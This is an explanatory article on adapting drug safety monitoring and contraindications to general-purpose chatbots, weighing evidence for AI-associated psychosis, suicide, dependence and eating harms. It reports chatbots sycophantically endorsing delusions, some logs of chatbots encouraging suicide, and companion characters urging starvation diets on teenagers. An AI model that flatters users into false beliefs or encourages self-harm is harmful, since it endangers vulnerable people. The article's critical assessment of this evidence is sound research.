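# Contraindications and Adverse Event Surveillance for General-Purpose Chatbots

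## How does drug safety monitoring work, and who has proposed it for AI?

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, chiefly after they go on sale. Regulators, manufacturers, doctors and patients all take part. Most of the work is collecting reports of suspected harm, looking for patterns, and changing the official advice on a medicine when a pattern is confirmed or, occasionally, withdrawing the medicine from sale. Since 2021, researchers in medicine and AI policy have proposed something similar for AI systems. More recent proposals cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people can use for any purpose without a doctor's approval.

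Drug safety monitoring grew out of disasters. The psychiatrist David Healy (2024) traces the case for reporting systems to chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that in rare cases stops the bone marrow from making blood cells. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. The US equivalent, MedWatch, began only in 1993, and by Healy's account it opened to reports from patients in 2004.

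### What trials miss, and what a label covers

A manufacturer has to test a new medicine in clinical trials before a regulator will approve it. Far fewer people take part in these trials than use the medicine once it is on the market. The trials generally involve no more than 3,000 people, as Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, and they tend to leave out the very young, the very old, and people who have other illnesses or take other drugs.

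The rule of three estimates how common a harm could be even if a trial finds no cases of it. If none of n participants is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Suppose that none of 3,000 participants has a seizure. If each person's risk is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. (The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) The true rate could therefore be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 2,000 seizures if 2 million people then took the drug. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, a trial of this size has about a 75% chance of finding no cases.

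Even this is optimistic for some harms, because the rule suits events that hardly ever happen to people who are not taking the drug. Depression and heart attacks are common anyway, so a few extra cases among 3,000 people would not stand out.

The antidepressant bupropion illustrates the other gap, which is that the main trials did not represent some patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for depression at the end of 1985. In 1986 the manufacturer postponed the launch after patients in a study of bulimia had seizures, and the drug went on sale in 1989 with a lower maximum dose.

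The drug's label, the official document that accompanies a prescription medicine, reflects that history. It gives an indication, the use for which the regulator has approved the drug, which for bupropion here is major depression. It also lists contraindications, conditions in which nobody should use the drug because the risk outweighs any likely benefit. Bupropion's include a seizure disorder and a past or present diagnosis of bulimia or anorexia. Warnings cover serious risks that call for care but do not rule the drug out, such as a rise in blood pressure. The most serious go into a boxed warning at the top of the label, the most prominent kind the FDA can require. Bupropion's boxed warning concerns suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children, adolescents and young adults. A doctor may still prescribe the drug to a 20-year-old with depression, but should watch that patient closely, and should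 choose another treatment if the patient has bulimia.

European labels also sort side effects by frequency, from "very common" (at least 1 user in 10) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000). By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people cannot establish that a harm is very rare, so that evidence has to come from use after approval.

Few patients study the label, and the system does not rely on them to. A doctor considering bupropion asks about seizures, eating disorders, alcohol and other medicines. The pharmacist checks the dose and any interactions with the patient's other prescriptions, then hands over a leaflet in plainer language. Contraindications work in practice because two trained people apply them to the particular patient, and either can refuse to provide the drug.

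### From a report to a decision

Suppose a patient with none of the listed risks starts bupropion and has a seizure two weeks later. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence that coincides in time with the use of a medicine, whatever the cause, so the seizure qualifies. It becomes an adverse reaction once there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the medicine caused it. The seizure might have come from the drug, a head injury, or undiagnosed epilepsy.

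Reporting systems collect suspected side effects without requiring proof that the drug caused them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), asks anyone who experiences a suspected side effect to report it, even if the cause is unclear or the leaflet already lists the effect. A doctor can rarely tell from one patient whether the drug was responsible, but several hundred reports from different places may reveal a connection.

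The patient, a relative or the doctor can send the report. It describes the patient, the drug, the dose and dates, the batch number, the event and its outcome, and any other medicines in use. Specialists then code the event using MedDRA, an international medical dictionary, so that a "fit" in one report and a "seizure" in another are filed under the same heading. In the United States, a report may go directly to the FDA through MedWatch or to the manufacturer, which must forward it as the regulations specify.

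For many years, American reports of adverse drug events went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), a name most of the research literature still uses. In March 2026 the FDA launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), to bring together reports on medicines, vaccines, devices, food and other products. The FDA says it had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven separate databases. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the change did not alter companies' duties to submit reports.

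In Britain, reports go to the Yellow Card scheme of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and in the European Union to the EudraVigilance database. National systems also send reports to VigiBase, a global database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden manages for the World Health Organization. The EU has sent its data there regularly since 2017, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*. VigiBase goes back to 1968. It held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to its resource profile, *VigiBase*.

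Regulators look for signals, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify investigation. A signal may be a cluster of similar cases, or a single harm that makes up a surprisingly large share of one drug's reports. The FDA publishes a running list of potential signals, titled *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. Listing a drug does not mean the agency has concluded that the drug caused the harm.

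Next, an assessor checks whether the problem in each case went away when the patient stopped the drug (a "dechallenge") and whether it came back when the patient took it again (a "rechallenge"). Rechallenge evidence is often missing because nobody would deliberately risk repeating a serious harm such as a seizure. The assessor also looks for other drugs or illnesses that would explain the event better, then assigns the case to one of six categories, ranging from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unassessable". To investigate the signal as a whole, regulators can use active surveillance, a planned search for the harm in the health records of a defined population.

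If the evidence supports the link, the regulator may add a side effect, warning or contraindication to the drug's label, restrict who can have the drug or, as a last resort, withdraw it. Doctors and pharmacists learn of label changes through the revised label. Reports keep coming in afterwards, so the regulator can revise its judgement again.

### Under-reporting and the missing denominator

Drug safety monitoring begins with spontaneous (unsolicited) reports, which have two weaknesses. Most harms are never reported, and the share that is reported varies. *Gap in Safety Detection* (Pkhakadze, 2026) estimates that voluntary systems capture 5–10% of serious reactions in the community. At that rate, 50 reports would represent 500 to 1,000 cases, but it would be unwise to apply this multiplier mechanically because the share varies. According to the FDA, publicity and time on the market are among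 the factors that influence whether people report. A burst of reports after a newspaper story may therefore reflect the publicity rather than an increase in harm.

Better forms do not seem to fix underreporting. Interviewed in Drug Safety Matters' *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues that efforts to raise reporting fail because they do not address clinicians' main motivation, which is the immediate care of their patients. He rejects the usual explanation that doctors are too busy. He would rather have doctors document reactions properly in the health record, where the information also helps the patient.

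The other weakness is that the reports lack a denominator, the number of people who used the product. Suppose drug A has 50 reports of seizures and drug B has 200. If a million people took A and ten million took B, then A has 5 reports per 100,000 users and B has 2, so A has the higher reporting rate despite having fewer reports. The database alone cannot reveal this. The FDA therefore warns visitors to its AEMS dashboard that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often an event occurs. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches* says more generally that such data are suitable for generating hypotheses but not for testing them. Analysts can partly work around the problem by comparing the mix of harms reported for different products, but this too yields only a hypothesis.

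### The product in question

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product offered for open-ended use. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) reports that ChatGPT alone has 900 million weekly users. A harm affecting 1 in 100,000 of them would affect 9,000 people, but a trial of 3,000 people would almost certainly contain no case. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users turn to these models for mental health. The same person may use a chatbot for both work and comfort, and *Technological folie à deux* describes the boundary between such uses as blurry and liable to shift over time.

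Some features of chatbots matter for safety monitoring. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means they flatter users and agree with them, sometimes even about a delusion. Many can also carry details from one conversation into the next, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. Conversations can last for weeks, and the clinical article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* raises concern about a minority of users who appear to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single message as the turning point. Companies also change the models often, so a chatbot can behave differently next month under the same name, whereas a bupropion tablet from this year's batch should be the same as one from last year's.

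### Carrying the method over to AI

In 2021, Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher who then led the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, coined the term "algorithmovigilance" for the proposal to monitor AI as regulators monitor drugs. He introduced it in a *JAMA Network Open* commentary on a study in which IBM scientists compared ways of reducing bias in algorithms that predict postpartum depression. His definition closely follows the one for drug monitoring. *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (Regenstrief Institute, 2021) gives it as the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare.

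Embí argued that nobody would give patients a new drug without first checking that it works and is safe, and that algorithms deserve the same treatment. He also thought algorithms were harder to study in one respect, because their performance changes with the data they receive, the setting, and the people who use them. A tool that helps in one hospital may therefore do harm in another. The term is now in common use in healthcare AI. By 2025 Salwei, Davis and colleagues, in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, were studying what hospital staff would need from a working system at Vanderbilt, where Embí had moved.

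In 2024, Balendran and colleagues, most of them epidemiologists in Paris, added detail to the outline by proposing an AI counterpart for each of five pharmacovigilance practices.

| Practice | For a medicine | Proposed for AI in healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Safety studies in larger and more varied populations | Tests on data from other hospitals, later dates and other clinical settings |
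| Case reporting | Reports from patients, clinicians and manufacturers | Reports from anyone in contact with the system, including its version and the events before the error |
| Data standardisation | MedDRA and a common report format | Shared terms for data, models and evaluations |
| Causality assessment | Dechallenge and rechallenge | Attempts to reproduce the error, and removal of components one at a time |
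| Dissemination | Label for professionals, leaflet for patients | Tables of known adverse events by frequency and seriousness, and a public database |

Causality at first seems easier to establish for AI than for drugs, because an engineer can feed an image back into a faulty diagnostic system as often as necessary with no risk to the patient. Balendran and colleagues also observe that developers can update an AI system far more easily than a company can alter a drug. But they list more things that can go wrong around the system, from scanners to hospital software, and a privacy problem, since investigators may need access to patients' records. They doubt that existing programmes such as MedWatch will be sufficient for systems that keep changing.

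Embí's commentary and the paper by Balendran and colleagues are about AI used in healthcare. Both discuss systems that do a defined job, such as reading scans, in institutions where trained staff might notice a mistake. Balendran and colleagues say their ideas apply beyond healthcare, but they do not work out how. A chatbot open to everyone has no clinical workflow around it. Replaying a conversation may reproduce the chatbot's words without showing how they affected the person reading them.

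A broader proposal came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts in September 2024 for advice on governing generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the resulting report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, has a chapter on adverse event reporting. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run, so its scope extends well beyond hospitals. The chapter presents reporting as a way for governments to learn about harms that nobody anticipated, and as a complement to trials and large studies.

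According to the chapter, anyone designing such a system must decide which events count, what a report contains, who must or may report, and who can see the results. Bommasani and colleagues favour mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. They would begin with a narrow, well-defined set of harms and widen it after periodic review, because overly broad criteria have overwhelmed reporting systems in other fields. This conflicts somewhat with the hope of catching unexpected harms, since a narrow list will miss whatever its drafters did not foresee, at least until the first review.

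The chapter also notes that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, and that the method works best for risks that regulators and industry both want to reduce. It lists modest cost among the benefits, yet cites an estimate that a comparable scheme for cyber incidents would cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though it argues that the benefits would probably far exceed that sum. It also raises the possibility of exempting developers from compulsory reporting if they test enough before release and publish a summary. Experience in medicine weighs against this exemption, because reporting exists to find the harms that testing before release is too small to detect, as the rule of three shows.

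In 2026 the proposal was extended to chatbots and mental health specifically. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, calls for regulators to adapt the Yellow Card scheme to mental health harms from AI and to make surveillance compulsory. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* asks for a public register open to health professionals, users and their families. The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* borrows medical vocabulary for a different reason. It argues that the label "AI-induced psychosis" is too narrow and implies a causal link that the evidence does not support. The distinction between an adverse event and an adverse reaction was made to handle the same problem of implying an unproven cause.

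Britain already has part of a safety monitoring system for AI. The Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about software and AI, and the MHRA has urged family doctors to use it for every adverse incident or suspected inaccuracy, as the doctors' magazine Pulse reported in *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. The request concerns tools used in clinical practice, such as those that transcribe and summarise appointments.

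## What harms have been linked to chatbots, and how strong is the evidence?

Five harms linked to chatbots recur in medical journals, news reports and lawsuits, and the evidence for each is incomplete in a different way.

| Harm | Best evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Deaths described in lawsuits and news reports, often with chat logs | An estimate of how many people would have died anyway |
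| Delusions and mania | Published case reports, clinicians' accounts, tests with simulated patients | A comparison with similar people who did not use chatbots |
| Emotional dependence | Many surveys, a study that followed adolescents over time, a randomised trial | A clinically tested way to measure it |
| Disordered eating | Harmful content on chatbot services, a few analyses of conversations | Evidence of what the content did to users |
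| Injury from wrong medical advice | A well-documented poisoning, doctors' ratings of chatbot answers | How often people act on bad answers |

The poisoning is the most fully explained case. In 2025 Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk, doctors at the University of Washington, described a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and then began to hallucinate. He had bromism, a condition that doctors often saw a century ago, when people took bromide as a sedative. Blood tests can detect bromide and its effects are well known, so there is little doubt about what made him ill. The chatbot's role is less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation, though ChatGPT did suggest bromide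 when they asked what could replace chloride.

Doctors' ratings give some idea of how often chatbots give dangerous answers. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which Rachel Draelos and colleagues put 222 realistic patient questions to four chatbots, and 16 physicians rated the 888 answers. The physicians judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of OpenAI's GPT-4o's answers unsafe. Newer models have since replaced the GPT-4o generation. The study also did not measure whether people would believe unsafe answers and act on them, which they would have to do to be injured.

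Clinicians and journalists use the term AI-associated psychosis for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, observe that the accounts feature delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking. They describe a man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who began by using ChatGPT for his son's homework and, over three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. In another case, a 26-year-old woman came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her doctors found in the chat log that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and assured her that she was not crazy. She had also been losing sleep and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute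 to psychosis.

Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) includes a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. She alleges that her teenage son killed himself in response to sexual and emotional abuse during an intense relationship with one of its characters. In suicide cases, the death is certain and the log may preserve everything the chatbot wrote, but the log cannot establish whether the person would have lived without reading it.

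Most of the evidence on disordered eating concerns what chatbots write. The same report describes dozens of characters on Character.AI that posed as weight-loss coaches or recovery guides, offered teenagers starvation diets and discouraged them from seeing a doctor. It does not include any follow-up on what happened to those teenagers.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure emotional dependence. Many of the questionnaires adapt scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinical assessments. One questionnaire classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. A threshold that includes so many users is probably too low to identify the people in trouble. Interviews are more informative about severity, though not about frequency. After the companion chatbot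 Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who likened the loss to the death of a loved one.

### What researchers have studied

That scoping review, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, is the broadest overview of the research so far. The reviewers found 3,137 papers and kept 119. They looked only for harms and left out papers on benefits, so their collection can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

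The review lists 22 kinds of harm, including false information, emotional manipulation and the sudden loss of a service someone relies on. All 22 come from 32 papers of theory and opinion, so the figure reflects the range of experts' concerns. The reviewers call this part of the literature speculative and say it is unclear how often the harms occur or how much they affect users. The list is useful to a monitoring scheme as a first draft of the categories on a reporting form, but it doesn't help predict which categories will receive the most reports.

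The more empirical papers have a different limitation. Of 29 on the use of chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested chatbots with scripted prompts, and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots. Scripted tests may understate harm because they usually start a new chat, while real users may have months of chat history, and replies can get worse as a chat goes on. They may also overstate harm, because real users can ignore a bad reply. The only survey in this group suggested that few regular users encounter harmful content.

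The review found only seven papers on AI-associated psychosis. Six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots with scripted prompts, so none measured what happened to patients.

The best-supported harm in the collection is worse performance on later tasks after handing mental work to a chatbot. Several experiments found this, and the reviewers think the results point to a causal effect. This harm rarely makes the news, and few people would think to file an adverse event report about a weaker essay. A scheme that depends on reports will therefore collect mostly accounts of dramatic harms, whatever the quality of the evidence behind them.

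### Cases that clinicians have collected

The Psychiatric Times report was an early attempt to catalogue these harms. Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and a student, Ramos, searched academic databases and news coverage from November 2024 to July 2025. They sorted the harms they found into categories including suicide, self-harm, psychosis, grandiose ideas, conspiracy theories, violence, sexual harassment and eating disorders. They call the result "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored these harms systematically.

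Their collection is useful as a list of possible harms but would be misleading as a count. It mixes cases involving real people with stress tests in which nobody was at risk, such as one where a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy. Its list of chatbots includes BetterHelp, which is mainly a service for reaching human therapists. Eight of the collection's 40 references are to one technology news site, Futurism.

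In January 2026, the New York Times reported accounts of patients' chatbot use from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Most of what they described was negative, though some mentioned benefits, such as practising skills between appointments. According to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health), a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with a chatbot. Some of these patients had no history of mental illness.

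A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento reported a denominator, which is less common. Of about 30 people she evaluated in a year over violent felony charges, two had delusions that chatbot use had intensified before the crime. Because the numbers are so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1% to 22%, and it describes people facing such charges, not chatbot users. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* describes the evidence on violence as limited, and two cases are too few to change that assessment.

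These clinicians are better placed than a journalist to recognise psychosis, and they often know the patient's history. But the newspaper heard from clinicians who had something to report, so even a hundred of them are no basis for estimating what share of the profession has seen such cases. Some cases may also have been counted twice. One account describes a health worker, on medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, who believed that her dead brother was communicating with her through a chatbot. She closely resembles the 26-year-old woman in the published case report and may well be the same person. Drug safety databases also receive duplicate reports, and their staff put considerable effort into removing them.

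### How a chatbot and a user might reinforce each other

The leading explanation for the delusion cases is that the user and chatbot increasingly reinforce each other's statements. *Technological folie à deux* makes this argument and takes its title from the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share.

Companies train their models using people's ratings of sample answers. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this makes the models sycophantic. Suppose a man types that his colleagues are plotting against him, and the chatbot elaborates on the idea fluently and confidently. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states his suspicion more firmly. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so his firmer statement shapes the next reply. If he also withdraws from his friends, he loses the people most likely to disagree with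 him.

Some invented numbers show how far this could go, even with someone who reasons quite carefully. Suppose the man initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the plot is real, or odds of 1 to 99. He assumes the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one, so he triples the odds whenever it agrees. After five agreements the odds are 243 to 99, or about 71%. But if the chatbot would have agreed in any case, its agreement is not evidence, and the probability should still be 1%. The man overestimated how discerning the chatbot was, and he counted five replies from one source as five independent opinions. *Technological folie à deux* cites research suggesting that the first mistake is typical of users. It adds that people with psychosis tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence, which would speed up the process.

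Experiments support parts of this account, and several show that chatbots endorse delusions. According to Columbia Magazine, when researchers at Columbia University gave chatbots prompts with clear signs of delusional thinking, about half the replies were appropriate, and about as many praised the delusions and offered advice on acting on them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* tested chatbots with simulated users and found the most concerning replies when the user appeared to have psychosis or mania, and the least concerning when the user appeared to have obsessive-compulsive disorder. A benchmark in the scoping review found that chatbots reinforced delusions more readily when the user only hinted at them.

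There is less evidence on how such replies affect people. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* summarises work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic chatbots made users more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to repair conflicts with other people. This is the most direct support for the human half of the loop, but it concerns everyday disagreements, and feeling surer of being right in a quarrel is very different from having a delusion.

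*Technological folie à deux* also reports a test of the complete loop without human participants. In 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work, each ten turns long, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. However, the simulated chatbot had been instructed to adopt one of six personas, some of which were designed to reinforce paranoia. The result shows that the loop can occur in simulated conversations, but not that a person would respond as the simulated user did.

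Real conversations suggest a somewhat different mechanism. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes a study of chat logs from people who had experienced delusional thinking while using chatbots. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. Over long conversations, the main driver was the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier statements. If that is right, training a model to flatter less may not be enough, because one early endorsement of a delusion could persist through the rest of the chat. Starting a new conversation might help more. But everyone in the study had experienced delusional thinking, and the same pattern might appear in equally long conversations that did no harm.

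### Illness may come before heavy use

Mania or early psychosis could lead to heavy chatbot use before anybody notices that the person is ill, and the chatbot would then look like the cause. Mania makes people sleep less and talk more, and a person in the early stages of psychosis may spend whole nights pursuing an idea that friends no longer want to discuss. Drug researchers call this reversal of cause and effect protopathic bias. For example, a patient takes a painkiller for the first symptoms of an undiagnosed disease, and the painkiller later seems to have caused the disease.

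There is decent evidence that distress often comes before emotional dependence on chatbots. In a study covered by the scoping review, Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. A randomised trial with 981 participants also supports this. The assigned chatbot conditions made no significant difference, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. However, a meta-analysis of 21 papers fits this pattern less well, because it found that loneliness was associated with more chatbot use and chatbot use with more loneliness.

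These findings cannot be applied directly to psychosis or suicide. Both are too rare for a trial of 981 people to settle whether chatbots cause them, so the argument has to rest on individual cases. Those who blame the chatbot often stress that the patient had no history of mental illness. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no one having a first psychotic episode has had one before.

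Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. In early records from Danish psychiatric services, a search of clinical notes found 38 patients with apparently harmful chatbot use, and these patients were already ill. Worsening an illness still counts as a harm for a safety regime, just as drug labels routinely carry warnings about medicines that aggravate an existing condition.

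### Which cases reach the press

Most people know about these harms from news reports. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 articles about specific cases. The search went back to November 2022, when ChatGPT was launched, but all 71 articles were published between mid-September 2025 and mid-January 2026.

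The 71 articles covered only 36 cases. The paper reports that suicide was the outcome in 57% of "cases", but this percentage counts articles (35 of the 61 with complete coding), so a death that five newspapers covered counts five times. The same problem affects the finding that 19 of 21 entries about minors involved a death, since a few widely reported lawsuits could account for most of those entries.

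Lawsuits seem to determine much of what gets covered. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues point out that litigation gives journalists named people and documents to quote. It also skews coverage towards deaths over milder harms. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned any other explanation for what had happened. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and police or medical records in just one.

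Selective coverage therefore explains much of the severity of the known cases. It does not explain what the chat logs contain, since journalists did not write them. It may also hide harm, because someone who recovers from a month of delusions without a lawsuit or a hospital stay is unlikely to appear in the news.

*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026), published by Futurism in October 2026, reported that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms", according to new research. The research was *Tool or Companion?*, which reviews existing studies and contains no new data. Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue that people should treat chatbots as tools. They think that chatbots amplify existing vulnerabilities and do not directly cause mental illness, and they present several of their ideas as hypotheses that still need testing. Dupré's text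 does say that the paper draws on earlier research, so the overstatement is mainly in the headline.

### How many cases would occur by chance?

With so many users, a large number will die by suicide or develop psychosis even if chatbots have no effect whatever. The World Health Organization's figures put the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. A 2019 meta-analysis by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues put new cases of psychotic disorder at about 27 per 100,000 a year. For ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, these rates give:

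- Suicides: 900 million × 9 / 100,000 = 81,000 a year, or about 1,560 a week.
- First psychotic episodes: 900 million × 27 / 100,000 = 243,000 a year, or about 4,700 a week.

These figures are rough because rates differ between countries and age groups, and ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. Even if the true numbers were half as large, they would far exceed the 36 cases in the press review.

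Timing does not establish a connection either. Of the articles that Chung and colleagues coded for timing, 20 reported an outcome within 48 hours of chatbot use. But someone who uses ChatGPT once a week, on a random day, has a 2 in 7 chance of having used it in any given 48 hours. At that rate, about 23,000 of the 81,000 people would die within two days of using ChatGPT by coincidence. The real figure would be higher, because many people use it more than once a week.

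The calculation does not show that chatbots are safe. If they raised the suicide rate among users by 1%, about 810 more people would die each year, and nobody would notice the increase in national statistics, which often change by more than that from year to year. Chatbots could also lower the rate. Some users of the companion chatbot Replika say it reduced their suicidal thoughts, and a 1% fall would be just as hard to detect.

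Some logs show a chatbot encouraging suicide. Coincidence could explain a death soon after such a conversation, but not the encouragement itself. These logs are still hard to interpret without knowing how many similar ones exist. OpenAI has estimated that roughly a million people in severe distress use ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them got a dangerous reply, 1,000 people would get one each week. Some of those people would have died anyway, and their logs would look much like those of people who died because of the reply.

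## Could a chatbot carry contraindications?

Chatbots could be dangerous for a few people even if they do little harm to most. A contraindication would require an identifiable group, evidence that chatbots are riskier for that group, and a risk that outweighs the benefit to them.

The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), guidance for drug companies, sets a strict test for contraindications. The risk must outweigh any potential benefit to any patient in the group, and there must normally be well-established evidence that the drug causes the harm. A company can also list a harm not yet seen in patients if, for example, animal studies make it likely, but "theoretical possibilities" do not count. If nothing passes the test, the contraindications section must read "None".

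A warning on a drug label needs only reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm. A boxed warning is for harms serious enough to affect the decision to prescribe, or for serious harms that careful use can prevent.

Doctors also distinguish absolute from relative contraindications. MedlinePlus' *Contraindication* gives an example of each. A pregnant woman must never take the acne drug isotretinoin because it can cause birth defects, while a doctor may allow aspirin for someone on the blood thinner warfarin if the benefit is greater than the risk. The FDA's test describes absolute contraindications. On an American label, a relative contraindication would usually appear as a warning.

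Some mental health software already has contraindications. The German online depression programme deprexis excludes people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or acute suicidality, according to the maker's page for doctors, *Prescribe proven relief for depression*. Psychiatric Times reported that the insomnia app Somryst excludes people with any disorder that sleep restriction makes worse, such as bipolar disorder. Each treats one condition, and Somryst's exclusion follows from a known part of its treatment. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to assess because the risk might come from the user's illness, how they use the chatbot, or a feature that the company could change.

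### Psychosis and mania

The most useful clinical data come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there since December 2022. It found 73 with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. In 28 of these patients, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots without incident, for example to find recipes.

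Of the 28 people whose psychosis got worse, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 whose chatbot use was uneventful. A contraindication for people with a history of psychosis would therefore have missed most of the cases. Nearly all of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication at some point, but excluding everyone who has would affect a vast number of people who are in no danger. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

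These figures do not show how much psychosis raises the risk. To work that out, we would need to know how many people with psychosis use chatbots without trouble, and *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that estimates of use among patients are largely absent. The 28 cases amount to 0.013% of the patients searched. Bergson and colleagues say this is in line with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But the resemblance means little, because the Vanderbilt figure counts patients whose clinicians recorded a harm over more than three years, while OpenAI's counts users with possible symptoms from any cause.

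Heavy use is a common feature of the worst cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people, an average of about 20,000 each. Half of their 4,761 conversations had no more than 14 messages, so more than nine-tenths of the messages came from the longer half. All 19 people had come to harm, so the logs cannot show that length is the cause. Length might matter because chatbots tend to stay consistent with their own earlier replies. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that this effect did more than flattery to keep delusional content going.

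Using a chatbot at night may be risky because it reduces sleep. Olisaeloka and colleagues include fatigue and sleep deprivation among the conditions in which users may drift from reality. Sleep loss from any cause can worsen bipolar and psychotic disorders, and Somryst's exclusions reflect this risk.

The choice of chatbot also matters. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models over 30 days with a simulated user who was developing psychosis, and found four patterns of response, each with its own potential for harm. The psychiatrist Stephan Taylor, quoted in Gavin's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*, says that in some cases a delusion faded after the person stopped using the chatbot or asked a different one. This is an informal dechallenge, though treatment or time could also explain the improvement. If switching chatbots does help,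 the illness alone cannot explain the delusion.

A blanket contraindication for psychosis fails the FDA's test, because a person with psychosis can safely get some benefit from a chatbot, such as a recipe. Long conversations about the person's delusion during an acute episode are much harder to defend. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests that clinicians explore a "digital safety care plan" with some patients to restrict their chatbot access while they are acutely ill. This would work like a relative contraindication, in which a doctor who knows the patient weighs the risk.

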